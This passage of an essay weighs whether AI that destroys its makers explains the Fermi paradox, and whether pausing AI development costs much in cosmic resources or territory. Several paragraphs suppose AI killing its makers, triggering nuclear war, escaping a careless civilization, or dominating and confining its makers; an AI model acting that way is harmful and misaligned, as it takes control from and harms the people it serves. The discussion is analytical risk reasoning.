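Garrett is pessimistic about slowing AI development because he thinks effective regulation will be very difficult, if not impossible. He expects that countries will be tempted to bend the rules and that the technology will advance faster than regulation. Even if every country complied, he thinks rogue organisations would be hard to control. He still urges governments to try to regulate AI.

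Garrett's explanation requires almost every civilization to fail. If 1% of them kept sending signals for a million years, the average lifetime would be about 10,000 years, and around 100 civilizations would be sending signals now. But the silence is much weaker evidence of failure if life is rare. Garrett notes that biologists suggest far lower chances of life and intelligence than the optimistic values he uses. If the combined chance is a million times lower, our galaxy produces a new civilization about once every hundred million years. The sky would then probably be silent today even if every civilization survived for a million years.

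A more serious objection is that an AI that destroyed its makers might then spread through space. If one civilization arose in our galaxy per century, about ten million would have arisen in the past billion years. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years. If one in a million of those civilizations had left behind an AI that spread, about ten such AIs would have had time to reach us. AI can therefore explain the silence only if it almost always destroys its makers and then almost never spreads.

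Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to space travel. One of his answers is that AI might end civilizations before it can survive without them, for example by setting off a nuclear war that destroys both. This could happen sometimes, but for this answer to work, it would have to happen almost every time.

Another possibility is that AIs do not want to expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that AI might lack the drives that evolution gives living things. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post, replies that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding. That seems right for most AIs that kill their makers, but one could do so by accident, or in a war they ordered it to fight, and still have no interest in expanding.

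AIs might also spread without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that a civilization with AI and automated industry would have good reasons to send out some probes that are hard to detect, such as to preserve knowledge or observe rare planets with life. If so, our failure to detect anyone would be evidence only against civilizations that visibly transform their galaxies. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) suggests that rapidly changing technology shortens the period in which others can detect a civilization. In that case, civilizations that stop sending signals may still be healthy.

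According to *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, whatever stops civilizations from becoming visible need not kill them. A dominant AI could keep its makers alive but confine them to a small region. If this is what usually happens, few civilizations may have gone extinct even though we see none, but most would have very little freedom.

None of this helps us much in estimating the share of civilizations that slow down. A careful civilization might fill its galaxy or stay at home, and so might an AI that escaped from a careless one. Unless we know which is more likely to be visible, we can learn little about how common each is from the fact that we see neither. Olson and Ord reach a similar result for civilizations that expand. In their model, a search that finds none leaves the estimate of *q* unchanged, because the number of young civilizations is so uncertain that we can't tell from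 the search whether few arise or few expand.

### Counting civilizations or their resources

The estimate so far counts each civilization once, whether it ends up with a single planet or a million galaxies. Predicting what will happen to most of the universe requires weighting each civilization by its successor's resources, as Riché does. For acausal cooperation, both the number of potential partners and their resources may matter.

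The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 civilizations are careful enough to pause for as long as they need to, that the other 940 are not, and that every civilization or successor that expands gets the same amount of space. If half of the careful civilizations expand, and the successors of 80% of the others do, the careful ones control about 4% of the settled space. Hanson fears that a government strong enough to ban AI might also ban starships, which could keep more of the careful civilizations at home. But if careless civilizations often destroy themselves and their machines, perhaps only 30% of them leave successors that expand, while 90% of the careful ones expand. The careful ones then control about 16% of the settled space, although they are 6% of civilizations.

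Pausing might also reduce a civilization's resources directly, since it would set out later.

### What does a century's delay cost?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives could be lost by delaying space settlement, since stars are burning now with nobody to use their energy. If advanced computers powered by the stars in our local supercluster could run human minds, each second of delay would lose the chance of about 10²⁹ lives. Even if people needed biological bodies, each second would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

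Bostrom takes these numbers as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, although they seem to favour racing. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes everything. He concludes that, for someone who wants to maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, since ten million years is one percent of a billion.

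A delay also puts some galaxies out of reach because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the region humanity could ever affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. This is one-fiftieth of the upper limit in Matolcsi's insurance scheme. The table shows the loss for longer delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
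|---|---|
| 100 years | About 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | About 0.02% |
| 100 million years | About 2% |
| 1 billion years | About 20% |

A century's delay would put about 300 of roughly 20 billion galaxies out of reach. By this measure, a hundred-year pause is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a good future by more than about one part in 50 million. These figures are based on the standard theory's prediction that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that theory.

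A hundred-year pause looks much worse to someone who cares mainly about people who are already alive. Almost all of them would die during it, including some whom advanced AI might have saved. Bostrom says that such a person would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Most politicians and voters probably think more like this person than like someone who measures the loss in galaxies, so the small loss on a cosmic scale does not make a species much more likely to want a pause.

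### Would neighbours take the space?

A civilization that delays could lose more if others are expanding towards the same galaxies. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced alien civilization we meet will probably be an AI, and that it would threaten humanity. He recommends, among other things, developing AI faster as a precaution. He quotes James Miller and D. Felton, who warn that a civilization that does not settle its neighbourhood may lose the resources there to others and eventually be overcome by them.

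Whether this is a good reason to hurry depends on how soon neighbouring civilizations might arrive. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates this with a model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they control.

The model starts from the question of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. The evolution of a technological species may require several very unlikely steps. If there are *n* steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Many small stars will shine hundreds of times as long as the Sun, so most technological species should appear on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and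 colleagues suggest that humans are early because grabby civilizations will have filled the universe by then, leaving no room for later species to evolve.

They also infer that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we would probably see some slower ones long before they reached us. By these estimates, such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years if they expanded too. Even in one of the faster scenarios, the chance of a meeting within about six million years is only 1%.

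A civilization that paused for a century would therefore lose very little territory. Suppose two civilizations expand towards each other at half the speed of light and would meet in 500 million years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, each would have travelled 250 million light-years. If one starts a century late, their border moves 25 light-years towards it. Even if it has neighbours on every side, it loses only about 0.00003% of its volume. That is around 15 times what it would lose from the expansion of the universe alone, but the lost region might not contain a single galaxy.

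The model's conclusion that other civilizations will reach humanity is disputed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* uses the same kind of reasoning about humanity's place among civilizations, but finds with about 85% confidence that no grabby civilization will ever enter the region humanity could affect. Under the self-indication assumption, however, many almost certainly will. Both approaches put the chance of contact within the next thousand years close to zero.

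These numbers count against Naudé's recommendation to hurry to build AI. In one scenario that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, even the light from a grabby civilization has only a one-in-20-million chance of reaching Earth in the next century. Hurrying would help only if another civilization arrived in the time saved, and even a tiny increase in the risk of losing control of AI would outweigh that benefit.

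Delay starts to matter when it lasts for millions of years. With the distances above, a civilization that started ten million years late would lose about 3% of its volume. One that paused forever and never left its planet would eventually lose everything beyond it to its neighbours, if it had any. That loss would be less bad if the neighbours valued much the same things, since they might put the galaxies to good use.
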